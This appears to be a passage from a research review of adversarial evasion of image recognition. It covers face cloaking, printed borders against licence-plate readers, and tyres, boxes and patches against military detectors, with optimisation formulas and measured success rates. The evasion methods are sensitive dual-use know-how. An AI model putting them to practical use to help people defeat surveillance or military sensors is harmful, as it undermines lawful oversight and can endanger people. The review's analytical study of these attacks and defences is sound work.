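The best-known cloaking tool is Fawkes, from the University of Chicago group that later wrote the review. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, start from the goal of moving a photograph's embedding as far as possible without visibly changing the picture:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x),\,\Phi(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\delta|<\rho$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $\delta$ the cloak, $\Phi$ the model that computes embeddings and $\rho$ the limit on visible change. To give the search a direction, the software picks a person $T$ whose embedding is very different from the user's and moves the photograph towards a picture of that person, $x_T$:

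$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x_T),\,\Phi(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\delta|<\rho$$

The person whose features the cloak imitates doesn't have to be in the company's database. The cloak works if the user's real face matches someone else's stored photos more closely than it matches the user's own cloaked ones, which is more likely in a bigger database. In one experiment, cloaking worked 68% of the time when the database contained only two people and more than 99% when it contained more than six.

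The researchers tested Fawkes on three commercial services, using photographs of one member of the team. They uploaded 50 cloaked photographs, then checked whether each service recognised the person in 32 unaltered ones. Ordinary cloaks prevented recognition in every trial on Microsoft Azure, in 34% on Amazon Rekognition and in none on the Chinese service Face++. The researchers then computed cloaks on a model they had trained to resist small changes, which helps cloaks transfer to other models. These cloaks worked every time on all three services. However, the test used only 32 pictures of one person, so it is weak evidence that Fawkes would protect the hundreds of thousands of people who later downloaded it.

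### LowKey

Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, objected that Fawkes assumes a company trains its model on each user's photographs, whereas large systems usually compare embeddings from a model that is already trained. Their own tool, LowKey, attacks several such models at once. Leaving out scaling factors, it looks for an altered photograph $x'$ that maximises

$$\sum_i\big[d_i(x,x')+d_i(x,G(x'))\big]-\alpha\,P(x,x')$$

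where $d_i$ is the squared distance between two pictures' embeddings in model $i$, measured after the software has found, aligned and cropped the face. $G$ blurs the altered picture, so that a company can't remove the cloak simply by smoothing it. $P$ measures how different the two pictures look to people, and $\alpha$ sets how much that matters.

The researchers tested LowKey on photographs of 530 celebrities, cloaking the stored pictures of 100 of them. For the Amazon test, they added a million pictures of other people. They then searched with unaltered photographs of those 100 celebrities.

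| Searches that found the right person | No cloak | Fawkes | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, first result | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, first 50 results | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, first result | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

The results for 50 candidates matter most to the police, since an investigator can look through a list. By that measure, Fawkes gave almost no protection, even though the researchers used its own code at the strongest setting. LowKey did extremely well against the services as they were at the time.

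### The company moves second

A few months later, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argued that no tool of this kind could protect people for long. Once a company has copied a photograph, the user can't improve the cloak on it, but the company can replace its model at any time. The company needs only one model that defeats the cloak while the person's face is still recognisable. Someone facing a live camera is in a better position, because they can change their disguise after the police have chosen their software.

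The company can also train its model on cloaked photographs, because the cloaking tools are public. The researchers ran photographs of half of the 530 celebrities through Fawkes and LowKey, then trained a model to give the cloaked and original versions similar embeddings. Before this training, the model misidentified people with cloaked photographs 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for everyone else. Afterwards, its error rate for people with cloaked photographs was no higher than for the average person.

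A company can defeat cloaking by switching to a better model, even if it knows nothing about the technique. The first version of Fawkes substantially raised the error rate of only one model, the one its designers had used to compute the cloaks. An April 2021 update worked against several standard models but failed against MagFace, a newer face recognition model, and against a version of OpenAI's general image model CLIP that researchers had adapted to faces. LowKey worked against MagFace but also failed against the adapted CLIP.

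These face tests show that cloaks can fail on models unlike the ones used to design them. They don't quite show that cloaks become less effective with age, because MagFace came out a month before the Fawkes update that it defeated, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. A separate experiment with software that sorts everyday images is better evidence of ageing. Adversarial examples that the researchers built against leading models from 2015 also fooled other models of that period, but had little effect on later ones.

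Updating Fawkes doesn't protect photographs that are already online. The new version's cloak fooled one model every time when used alone, but the model's error rate was only 6% when half of a person's pictures carried the old cloak and half carried the new one.

The researchers also trained a detector that found cloaked photographs with 99.8% precision and recall, so a company could discard them and keep any clean ones. They warn that the police might take an interest in people who use cloaks. As with morph detectors, though, most flags would be false if cloaking were rare. About half the photographs in the test were cloaked, so the detector's precision implies that it flags roughly 0.2% of clean photographs. If one photograph in a thousand were cloaked, about two flags in three would be wrong.

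The experiments used celebrity photographs that were already cropped and aligned, and only one person cloaked their photographs at a time. Both conditions may have made the company's task easier. But the researchers counted only the first search result, which favours the person hiding.

### Photographs that are already online

Most people who start cloaking have years of unaltered photographs online, some of them posted by friends or employers. Shan, quoted in Identity Week, suggested posting more cloaked photographs until they outnumber the others. Whether this works depends on how the company combines a person's pictures. Suppose Ana has 99 cloaked photographs that score 0.10 against a new picture of her, and one old photograph that scores 0.80. Her average score is about 0.11, which would hide her well. But a search for the closest photograph finds the old one at 0.80, no matter how many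 cloaked ones she posts.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested a search of the second kind and found that one unaltered photograph was enough to defeat the existing tools. A company could also ignore every picture posted after cloaking tools appeared and match people against older ones. The researchers therefore consider the game "already lost" for most users, even if someone invents a perfect cloak. Cloaking could also leave some people worse off, because they might post photographs they would otherwise have kept private.

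### How the Fawkes team responded

The Fawkes team at first tried to keep up with changes to facial recognition systems. In early 2021 it reported signs that Microsoft had trained Azure to resist Fawkes, and it quickly updated the tool, according to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition*. Emily Wenger, one of the tool's developers, described a "cat-and-mouse arms race" with Azure, the University of Chicago reported. One objection, about timing, is that such updates can protect only new photographs.

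By the end of 2021 the group had largely accepted this point. In their review, Wenger and colleagues acknowledge that no existing tool protects strongly against recognition systems that keep changing, and that a company that keeps adapting may always defeat cloaking eventually. They still consider the approach promising if people can corrupt their stored pictures consistently, and they suggest that social media platforms do the cloaking. A platform could cloak photographs that a user's friends post, and could also make scraping harder. This would deal with many of the stray photographs, but neither a platform nor a user could update the cloak on a photograph that somebody had already copied.

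The critics conclude that only legislation can help. Wenger, of the Chicago group, said that regulation might help in the long run but wouldn't stop companies from exploiting loopholes, according to the university's account of the interview. Fawkes had been downloaded more than 840,000 times by May 2022, and BGR reports that it was still available in early 2026.

### DiffProtect and the change of task

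Newer tools use generative AI to make the changes look natural. *DiffProtect* (Liu, Lau and Chellappa, 2023) uses a diffusion model, the kind of AI behind many image generators. The software splits a photograph into one code for the main features of the face and another for fine detail, then adjusts the first code and regenerates the picture, perhaps with a slightly different expression or face shape. In a user study for the 2026 journal version, people preferred the results to those of rival tools about 80% of the time, according to The Debrief's *New DARPA-Funded AI Tool Can Defeat Modern Facial Recognition Systems*.

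DiffProtect's tests, however, measured impersonation. The software made each photograph resemble a chosen other person, and models matched 53% to 78% of the photographs to that person, depending on the model and the collection of faces. As passport morphs show, a picture that matches one person can still match another, so the published success rates don't measure how often a search with a new photograph of the user would fail.

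The commercial tests have the same limitation. On Face++, the altered photographs averaged confidence scores of 62.8% and 58.03% against the chosen person in two collections. These scores were higher than those of rival tools, but they don't show how many photographs Face++ would have declared a match. According to The Debrief, the later tests included Aliyun, a Chinese cloud service, and the researchers acknowledge that long-term protection depends on how recognition technology develops.

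### What tests in 2026 found

Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, examined how designers tested 13 protection methods, including DiffProtect. Most gave the recognition model the whole photograph or a simple box around the face. A working system aligns the face and crops it closely, which enlarges it and recalculates the pixels, and a fine pattern designed for one grid of pixels can lose its effect on another. LowKey allowed for alignment in 2021, but later designers dropped the practice.

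The researchers passed the same altered photographs through a realistic process and checked whether each still matched its original. They used a standard attack and one of their own that concentrates the changes where they matter most, usually the face. The four older models date from 2016 to 2019, and neither attack was designed using the three newer ones.

| Photographs that no longer matched their originals | Whole photograph | Aligned and cropped |
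|---|---|---|
| Standard attack, four older models | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| Standard attack, three newer models | 40.9% | 1.9% |
| Concentrated attack, four older models | 92.9% | 86.0% |
| Concentrated attack, three newer models | 75.5% | 35.1% |
| Concentrated attack designed for alignment, three newer models | 93.0% | 83.9% |

Commercial services were also harder to fool than the usual tests suggested. Those tests predicted that the standard attack would provide 72% protection, but it provided about 13% on Face++ and 8% on Amazon Rekognition. Designing the two attacks for alignment raised their protection on Face++ by 27 and 43 percentage points.

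The 83.9% in the last row is the most encouraging result for cloaking because it comes from models that the attack's designers hadn't used. It may understate the protection, because a photograph is harder to separate from its own original than from a different picture of the same person. But a person with ten photographs needs all ten cloaks to work, and if each had an independent 84% chance, that would happen only about 17% of the time. The newer models also already existed, and nobody had trained them to resist these cloaks.

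*Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (2026) comes closer to addressing the timing problem. Its method trains the cloak against software that tries to restore the original face, which makes the cloak more robust to the restoration attacks tested. But the training can't include restoration methods that don't exist yet, and the paper doesn't present its method as a general solution.

None of these methods solves the timing problem, and it is doubtful that any cloak can, because people want their friends to recognise them in the pictures they post. A cloaked photograph therefore has to keep the features by which people recognise a face, and a future model that relies on the same features could recognise it too. A tool could remove more of these features, as DiffProtect begins to do when it changes the shape of a face, but friends would probably notice a change large enough to defeat such a model.

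## Disrupting automatic licence-plate readers

Drivers who want to hide from plate-reading cameras must keep their licence plates readable to people, a constraint like the one on cloaked photographs. Some have tried to make their plates unreadable only to software. OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) reports that more than 5,000 US law enforcement agencies use technology from Flock Safety, an Atlanta company. The advocacy group DeFlock counts more than 130,000 plate readers of all makes on American streets.

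### From a passing car to an alert

One model finds the plate in the picture and draws a box around it. A second reads the characters inside the box, and the software also predicts which state issued the plate. The software stores the number with the time and place. According to the City of San Diego's (2025) report on its Flock cameras, the system may also record the vehicle's make, model and colour. The California State Auditor explains that the software then compares the number with *hot lists* of vehicles the police are looking for and issues an alert if it finds a match.

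An altered plate can make the model that detects plates miss it, which leaves the model that reads the characters with nothing to read. It can also make the second model misread a character. Unlike a face match, an exact search for a plate number fails if even one character is wrong.

Flock says its cameras read more than 96% of characters correctly in optimal conditions, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Are Flock's AI-Powered License-Reading Cameras?*, which quotes an investigation by Business Insider. If a camera had an independent 96% chance of reading each of seven characters correctly, it would get the whole plate right $0.96^7$, or about 75%, of the time. The company also claims to capture 93 plates in 100 accurately, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026). Both claims can be true only if the errors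 cluster on a few bad pictures or the rate per character is nearer 99%.

### Benn Jordan's test plates

In 2025 the YouTuber Benn Jordan published a video in which software failed to read plates carrying adversarial noise. According to a transcript on the note-taking site Coconote, he set out to test four systems: Rekor, Plate Recognizer, OpenALPR and a version of YOLO, the family of detectors that patterned clothes also target. Some patterns caused misreads, and others stopped the software from finding a plate. Jordan said that not all the patterns worked but gave no success rate. The Decoder's *YouTuber draws attention to AI-powered mass vehicle surveillance in the U.S* names only YOLO and OpenALPR as systems he confused.

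Jordan ran his test on a camera he had built himself after taking apart a Motorola police unit. He did not test a Flock camera, and said he would not take Flock's hardware apart in the video. The digital rights group EFF nevertheless writes that the noise "completely prevented Flock devices" from recognising his plate. The video doesn't show Flock's cameras failing, but attacks often transfer between models, so it is a good reason to test them.

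Flock's published replies to its critics do not address altered plates. Flock Safety (2025) responded to a researcher's paper on the security of its devices, and another Flock Safety page disputes a video whose makers claimed to have hacked 80,000 cameras.

In a demonstration at the Def Con security conference in August 2026, security professional Bill Swearingen and the YouTube channel Donut Media covered a Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a Flock camera. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen said, according to TechSpot. He was assessing his own invention, and was promoting patterned clothes on Kickstarter at the time. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* notes that he gave little technical detail. It also infers from his success against 11 open-source programs that the patterns can fool Flock cameras, which doesn't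 follow.

### Printed borders at up to fifty feet

The most thorough physical test so far used a printed border around a real plate, leaving the plate uncovered. Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, designed the border for one car, one plate and one open-source reader to which they had white-box access. AI coding tools wrote all the software, and the attack cost less than $100. An attacker who already has the model therefore needs little skill or money, but the designers of a police system have no reason to share theirs.

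They photographed the car from 5 to 50 feet away (1.5 to 15 metres) and from up to 20 feet to either side, in four kinds of light. They also took pictures from a drone to test steeper angles.

| Condition | Change in correct reads with the border |
|---|---|
| Added digitally to photographs | −72.5% |
| Printed, all physical tests | −49.2% |
| Printed, full sunlight | −60.0% |
| Printed, night with camera flash | +35% |

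These are relative changes. If the reader handled 50 photographs in 100 without the border, a 60% reduction would leave 20.

The border backfired under flash because a licence plate reflects light straight back at the camera, which made its characters stand out sharply. The reader's main difficulty was finding the plate, and the researchers think the border helped by directing the software to it. Jordan's transcript describes police readers that send out an infrared flash at night and photograph the reflection from the plate. Of the tests, the flash test that the attack failed is the most like a police camera at night, but infrared may not affect the border in the same way as a phone's flash, and the researchers leave infrared cameras for future work.

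A second border was meant to make the reader output a chosen number that differed from the real one in two characters (impersonation). This worked in 13.8% of the physical tests, and in 17.8% of those at dusk.

An older study, *GRAPHITE* (2020), tested printed stickers on the frames around two expired plates in more than 700 photographs. It reports success rates of 82.5% for a Washington plate and 67.5% for a Michigan one. However, the software read the Michigan plate correctly in only 82.5% of pictures without the stickers, and in 32.5% with them. This reduction of about 61% is close to the newer border's result in sunlight.

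Defenders may be able to remove such patterns, but this is disputed. Kalidasu and Ganapathy suggest compressing each picture and sharpening it again, which can destroy adversarial detail. Jordan argues that this is poorly suited to plate readers, because they must output the exact text. Fine patterns like his seem more vulnerable to this treatment than the large shapes in the printed border. The researchers suggest countering the border by limiting how strongly any feature can activate the model. They didn't test either defence, and they declined to try the border on commercial readers.

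### Florida's law on obscured plates

Until October 2025, a Florida driver who obscured a licence plate committed a noncriminal traffic infraction. The Florida Legislature's *CS/CS/HB 253* (2025) made it a second-degree misdemeanour, which in Florida can mean up to 60 days in jail. The law also created offences involving a "license plate obscuring device", which the Florida Senate summarises:

| Conduct | Offence | Maximum prison or jail term |
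|---|---|---|
| Buying or possessing a device | Second-degree misdemeanour | 60 days |
| Making, selling or distributing one | First-degree misdemeanour | 1 year |
| Using one to help commit a crime or avoid arrest for it | Third-degree felony | 5 years |

According to WOGX's *New Florida license plate law*, the ban covers anything that prevents the recording of a plate's main features. Police in Casselberry, near Orlando, said one purpose was to make sure automated systems can read plates. A driver could therefore be penalised for a plate that officers can read but automated systems cannot.

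States word their licence-plate rules differently. Kalidasu and Ganapathy argue that their border is legal in Texas because it sits outside the plate and covers none of its text. They base this on the statute and earlier cases about ordinary plate frames, so a court could disagree. EFF advises against copying Jordan's method because some states ban obscured plates.

### Misreads without an attacker

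Dirt and ordinary plate frames can accidentally disrupt plate readers, as adversarial borders are designed to do. According to extracts on Slashdot, a Flock manager suggested that police in Roseville, California, ask drivers to remove frames that made an "E" look like an "F", but the department refused.

The Roseville Police Department reports that 71% of alerts for stolen or felony vehicles (1,011 of 1,427) were misreads. Flock blamed older hardware and cameras placed higher and further from the traffic than it recommends. It also said that performance had since improved significantly, which the police disputed.

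The 71% is the share of alerts that were false, not the share of plates misread. Suppose a million cars pass, 100 of them wanted, and the reader gets 93% of plates right. It correctly flags 93 wanted cars and misreads about 70,000 plates. If one in 300 of those misreads matches a number on the hot list, the reader also sends about 233 false alerts, or 71% of the total. A reader can therefore be as accurate as Flock claims and still send the police mostly false alerts.

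There are few independent measurements of how accurate plate readers are. The research firm IPVM tested Flock's readers in 2021 and found that they got the state wrong in about one read in ten, according to Slashdot. IPVM said that Flock then blocked it from buying cameras for testing. Oak Park, Illinois, published regular reports before it dropped Flock in 2025. The Institute for Justice found that, in a typical period, police released the driver because of data problems in at least a third of the traffic stops that followed a Flock alert.

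The institute, which is suing two cities over their plate readers, initially identified 27 wrongful stops and similar cases since 2018. In nearly two-thirds of them, officers pointed guns at innocent people before realising the mistake. Machine errors caused only about a third of the cases. In the rest, officers entered the wrong information or misinterpreted the system's output.

### Checking the alert

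In April 2024, a Flock camera in Toledo, Ohio, read a "7" on Brandon Upchurch's plate as a "2". Police held him at gunpoint, set a dog on him and jailed him for several hours. He later settled a lawsuit against the city and an officer for $35,000. According to the lawsuit, as reported by the New York Beacon, the officer had read the real number to a dispatcher, who told him it did not match the stolen car's, but the officer called for backup anyway.

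Roseville says none of its 1,011 misreads led to a stop or an arrest. A dispatcher there compares the photograph with the listed number and asks the agency that listed the plate whether it still wants the car. An officer then has to confirm the number on the car itself.

Checking an alert against the photograph would also defeat an impersonation attack, because the true number is still legible there. As with watchlist cameras, checking alerts can't help with evasion, and it doesn't cover the millions of routine reads that go straight into the database. If a border around the plate made the software record another driver's number, a later search could place that driver's car near a crime, and only an investigator who opened the photograph would see the mistake.

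A correctly read plate can still trigger a false alert if the hot list is wrong. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) examined two months of alerts from Axon cameras inside police cars. Officers confirmed 161 alerts as accurate plate matches, but the cars turned out not to be stolen. Another 337 alerts led to recovered vehicles. The problem was the records, and the police department blamed delays by other agencies and by owners in clearing plates from the list, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*. Press accounts turned these numbers into a 32% error rate for the cameras, which Jalopnik wrongly attributed to Flock. The department nevertheless let its Flock contract expire after the review.

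*On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the car journalist Joel Feder's account of how an incomplete entry led Flock's software to flag his borrowed Range Rover in Minnesota in June 2026. Someone had recorded a stolen New Jersey plate as 34 DTM, leaving out two small digits in the middle, and the Range Rover's plate had the same five large characters. A Flock representative said the software had found what the police asked for. It would have flagged the car even if it had read the small digits, because police want alerts on partial plates.

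Partial matching makes altered plates less useful, since a misread outside the part that police entered doesn't matter. But allowing wrong characters also produces more false matches. If each of seven positions can hold any of 36 letters and digits, a system that allows one wrong character accepts 7 × 35 = 245 extra numbers for every plate on the list. Allowing two, which is enough to match a plate that the printed border has caused to be misread as another, adds more than 25,000. The extra alerts would fall mostly on innocent people, as with lowering a face-match threshold to catch people in disguise.

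### The rest of the car

Cameras can still record a car's other features when its plate is hidden. Schneier (2026), in *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates*, quotes a 2024 company presentation on what Flock calls a "Vehicle Fingerprint". Police can search for decals, bumper stickers and roof racks without a full plate, and can look for vehicles that seem to be travelling together. Cameras can also record cosmetic damage, according to Jordan's video.

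If 100,000 cars pass a city's cameras in a day and one in 500 is a silver hatchback of a particular model, there are 200 candidates. If one in 100 of those has a dented rear door, only two remain, and an investigator can look at both photographs. Investigators could also search for a conspicuous pattern around the plate.

The driver also has to avoid a correct read at every camera on the route, because a single one can link the plate number to the car's other features. If a reader normally gets 90% of plates right and a border cuts that by 60%, each camera still has a 36% chance of reading the plate correctly. The chance of passing five cameras without a correct read is $0.64^5$, or about 11%, if the results are independent, but they may not be. In Roseville, the software kept reading the same driver's "9" as an "8", so a border that causes a misread at one camera may well do the same at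 others running the same software.

Vehicle features can narrow a search, but they don't identify a specific car. In 2025, San Diego police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking and had no plate number. Flock's system found one that had been five miles away at the time. Officers arrested all three people in it, and one passenger spent nearly a month in jail, according to the Institute for Justice. IPVM's test had found that the system regularly got vehicles' type and make wrong. If altered plates became common, police would have to rely more on vehicle features, and they would mistake more owners of similar cars for suspects.

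## Fooling military image recognition with tyres and cardboard boxes

Much cruder changes than the calculated patterns used against plate readers and person detectors can also confuse image recognition. In 2023, Russian forces began laying car tyres on parked bombers, and a US military technologist later said that tyres on a plane's wings confuse many models. A group of US Marines got past an experimental sensor with a cardboard box.

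### Tyres on the bombers

On 28 August 2023, a satellite photographed a Tu-95 bomber at Engels air base, deep inside Russia, with tyres on its wings and fuselage. Cotovio and Mezzofiore count two such bombers in their CNN report, *Russia is covering aircraft with car tires*. A picture of a Su-34 combat jet covered with tyres appeared soon afterwards. Bombers at Engels still had tyres on them in June 2025, according to www1.ru's *Tires in Place* (2025).

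The pictures don't show why the tyres were there. A NATO official told CNN that the alliance believed they were meant to protect against drones, and a researcher suggested they might stop fragments from an explosion overhead. The Aviationist's *Some Of The Russian Tu-95s Covered With Car Tires Miss Engines* (2023) reports that some of the covered bombers had no engines, so others wondered whether these were retired aircraft serving as decoys.

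Another theory is that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) explains that some missiles carry an infrared camera and compare its picture with a stored library of targets. Ukraine had recently acquired missiles with infrared cameras. Tyres could break up the aircraft's outline, which the matching depends on, and they could also stop some fragments.

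In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that if you put tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone took this as confirmation of why Russia was putting tyres on its planes, but the transcript in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024) shows that she called it a "classic unclassified example" and didn't mention Russia in that passage. Her remark is good evidence that tyres can confuse some models, although she gave no error rates. It is little evidence of what Russian commanders intended.

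Russia also painted silhouettes of aircraft on the ground at several bases, and The War Zone reports that one painted Tu-95 at Engels had tyres lying across it. The tyres were probably there to make the painting look more realistic. If tyres make software overlook a real bomber, they might make it overlook a painted one too, which would defeat the decoy's purpose. But they could help deceive a person, or a model that had learned what a tyre-covered bomber looks like.

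### The Marines and the sensor

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the former Pentagon analyst Paul Scharre describes a test of a people-detection system from Squad X, a programme run by the US military research agency DARPA. The developers spent six days training the system with a team of Marines, according to Business Insider. They then put it in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to touch it without being detected.

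HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* reports that Marines easily defeated the robot's system. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling the whole way, and another walked up disguised as a fir tree. The story is one person's recollection, so it shows that such tricks can work but not how often.

The usual explanation is that the developers had trained the algorithm on people walking. Training looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the average loss over $n$ training pictures as small as possible:

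$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a picture and $y_i$ the right answer. If none of the pictures shows a somersault, the model is not penalised for failing to recognise one. Even if one picture in 10,000 showed one, missing it would lower the model's accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

More varied training pictures would probably help software detect the somersaulting Marines, because their bodies were in full view. They would help less with the box, which hid any human shape. A guard would be suspicious of a box crossing a road, but software that detects only people wouldn't flag it. The software would also need to check for objects that move when they shouldn't.

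### Unfamiliar and optimised inputs

The box was an adversarial example in the broad sense, because the Marines used it to make a model fail. The tyres were too, if they were meant to deceive software. An *optimised* adversarial example is one that an attacker has adjusted to exploit a particular model or a stand-in for it. There is no sign that anyone calculated where to put each tyre. The tyres and the box may have worked because they were unlike the training pictures.

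Experiments with patches can separate the two effects by comparing an optimised pattern with a random one of the same size. Dutch researchers, including defence ministry staff, digitally placed patches on aircraft seen from above (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020, *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*). They used the method that had earlier hidden people from a detector. Woo and Lee did much the same with patches on car roofs (2026, *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*).

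| Average precision | No patch | Random pattern | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, small patch | 100 | 94.0 | 37.8 |
| Aircraft, large patch | 100 | 52.3 | 5.6 |
| Car, roof patch | 56.2 | 20.0 | 6.0 |

The small patch was a tenth as wide and as long as the box around the aircraft, or about 5 metres across on a bomber with a 50-metre wingspan. The large one was twice as wide and as long. A random pattern produced about a tenth of the total loss with the small aircraft patch, half with the large one and nearly three-quarters with the car patch. An attacker who can cover enough of an object may therefore not need a calculated pattern, so rows of tyres along a wing could plausibly work.

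Woo and Lee nevertheless attribute the drop mainly to the optimised pattern. Their confidence scores support this, since the optimised roof patch cut the detector's confidence by 73% and the random one by only 29%, but the precision figures in the table are evidence against it. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) reports a similar problem in simulations, where between half and nine-tenths of the apparent success against detectors came from merely placing an object of that size on the vehicle.

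### From a simulated patch to a real one

Adhikari and colleagues never printed their patches. Shrestha and colleagues printed theirs, stuck them on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances that imitated a drone's view. None of the 21 valid trials hid the vehicle. If the trials were independent, the highest success rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

$$1-0.05^{1/21}\approx0.133$$

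or 13.3%. The researchers' simulation had given a rate of 12.1%, which would produce 21 failures in a row about 7% of the time. The test was therefore too small to show that printing had ruined the patch.

Full-size tests have gone better for the attacker. Woo and Lee present physical results, which their table credits to a 2022 study by Du and colleagues. Paper patches about 1.2 metres long lay on the roofs of real cars, and cameras filmed the cars from about 40 and 60 metres up. Depending on the car and lighting, the detector's average confidence fell to between 20% and 75% of its usual level. If a car normally scored 0.90 and the cut-off for detection were 0.40, the strongest result would lower the score to 0.18 and hide the car, while the weakest would lower it only to about 0.67, so the detector would still find the car.

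Those patches targeted a detector that the attackers could inspect. Success also depends on the camera's height. In the simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, an attack on a model that labels every pixel succeeded 69% of the time from 19 to 30 metres up, but only 4% from 50 to 63 metres. Many military drones and all satellites fly much higher, although their lenses may make up for some of the distance.

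### Whether the difference matters to a defender

A bomber that the software misses is equally safe whether the cause was an optimised pattern or a pile of tyres, but the cause affects how the software's operator can fix the problem. Keeping the model secret makes an optimised pattern harder to design, but it does nothing against tyres, because nobody needs to see the model to use them. Retraining on pictures of tyre-covered bombers might well solve the tyre problem, but it works less well against optimised patterns, since an attacker with access to the new model can calculate another one.

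Moore's main point was that retraining may be too slow to keep up with unfamiliar objects. If it takes six months to teach a model about tyres, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. If the enemy changes the covering every 30 days, a model that takes six months to update is always out of date, while one that takes a week is out of date about a quarter of the time.

Moore therefore wanted troops to label new pictures and retrain models themselves. About 100 companies applied to supply software for a trial, and Central Command chose five. Five groups of users were to try the models the following month without help from the companies' engineers.

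DARPA's programme on defences, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), started from attacks that make imperceptible changes to a model's inputs, which DARPA's *GARD* page describes as the focus of existing research. The programme also worked on attacks with physical objects. DARPA (2021) announced several public resources, including Armory, a testbed for testing defences against known attacks, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an existing software library that the programme was improving. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the programme had passed some defences to the Pentagon's AI office and was due to wind down in fiscal 2024.

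These tools make it easier to check a developer's claim that a model is robust. They can't provide the guarantee in the programme's name, because a model that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new disguise. Testing with known attacks is more useful for optimised patterns, which a computer can generate by the thousand, than for disguises like cardboard boxes, which a person has to think of.

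### The attack of June 2025

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 small drones that it had smuggled into the country in trucks. Video from the drones shows tyres on some of the bombers they flew over. Africk concludes in *Ukraine's strike on Russian bombers avoided decoy aircraft* that neither the tyres nor the decoy aircraft misled the drones. Ukraine said it had hit more than 40 aircraft, while the defence intelligence company Janes identified 22 as damaged or destroyed. The losses included an estimated 11 strategic bombers, according to Xiaodon Liang's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (2025).

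An operator and AI jointly piloted each drone in the raid, with the AI following a planned route if the signal dropped, according to an Associated Press report carried by This Is Tucson. The raid shows that tyres didn't stop this kind of attack, but not whether they would defeat a weapon that chose its target without human help, because a person watching the video could recognise a bomber under its tyres.

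The role of image recognition is unclear. Litnarovych's *Museum Bombers Reportedly Helped Ukraine Strike Russian Air Bases* repeats a claim that Ukraine trained its targeting software on old Soviet bombers in a museum. If so, the training pictures presumably showed bare wings, and the software would not have been trained to recognise aircraft covered in tyres. Measuring the tyres' effect would require knowing how often the software found covered and uncovered aircraft without an operator's help. Neither Ukraine nor Russia appears to have published such figures.

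Whether tyres and cardboard boxes can fool image recognition will matter more as drones do more of the targeting themselves. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reported that Russia and Ukraine were increasingly building machine learning into new drones, for tasks that can include recognising targets and steering the final approach.

### What radar, infrared and people add

A painted aircraft may look convincing to an ordinary camera overhead, but it is flat, and radar satellites respond to an object's shape and material. They build images from microwave echoes, which also lets them see through cloud. Africk notes that Russia put debris on some of its painted decoys, apparently to make them more visible to radar. The Aviationist's *Russian Helicopters Land On Painted Decoy Fighter Silhouettes Undermining Deception Attempt* (2024) reports that tyres visibly changed a Tu-95's radar signature.

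Infrared cameras record heat, and rubber warms and cools differently from metal. A drone manufacturer told CNN that tyres might reduce a bomber's heat signature but that infrared cameras would still see the aircraft. As with patterned clothes, a disguise has to work on every sensor at once, but a cheap drone may carry only one camera. Justin Bronk of the British think tank RUSI thought the painted jets were probably meant to deceive such drones.

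People can use context that a simple shape detector ignores. At a base in Crimea, a Russian attack helicopter parked on top of a painting of an Su-30 fighter. British defence intelligence said that such landings completely undermined the deception, since a helicopter can't park on a real jet. People may also notice the optimised patches, which may have to be colourful to fool the software. When Adhikari and colleagues made their small patch less colourful, it worked much less well.

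But analysts can only judge the pictures that the software shows them. Adhikari and colleagues describe a system in which software searches drone footage and passes its detections to an operator, who confirms or rejects them. As with watchlist cameras, the operator can dismiss a decoy but never learns about a bomber that the software missed. To catch these misses, analysts can check a random sample of the pictures in which the software found nothing. If 20 of 10,000 such pictures contained a hidden aircraft, a daily sample of 500 would include at least one of them on about 64% of days. Analysts could then label it and use it to retrain the model.
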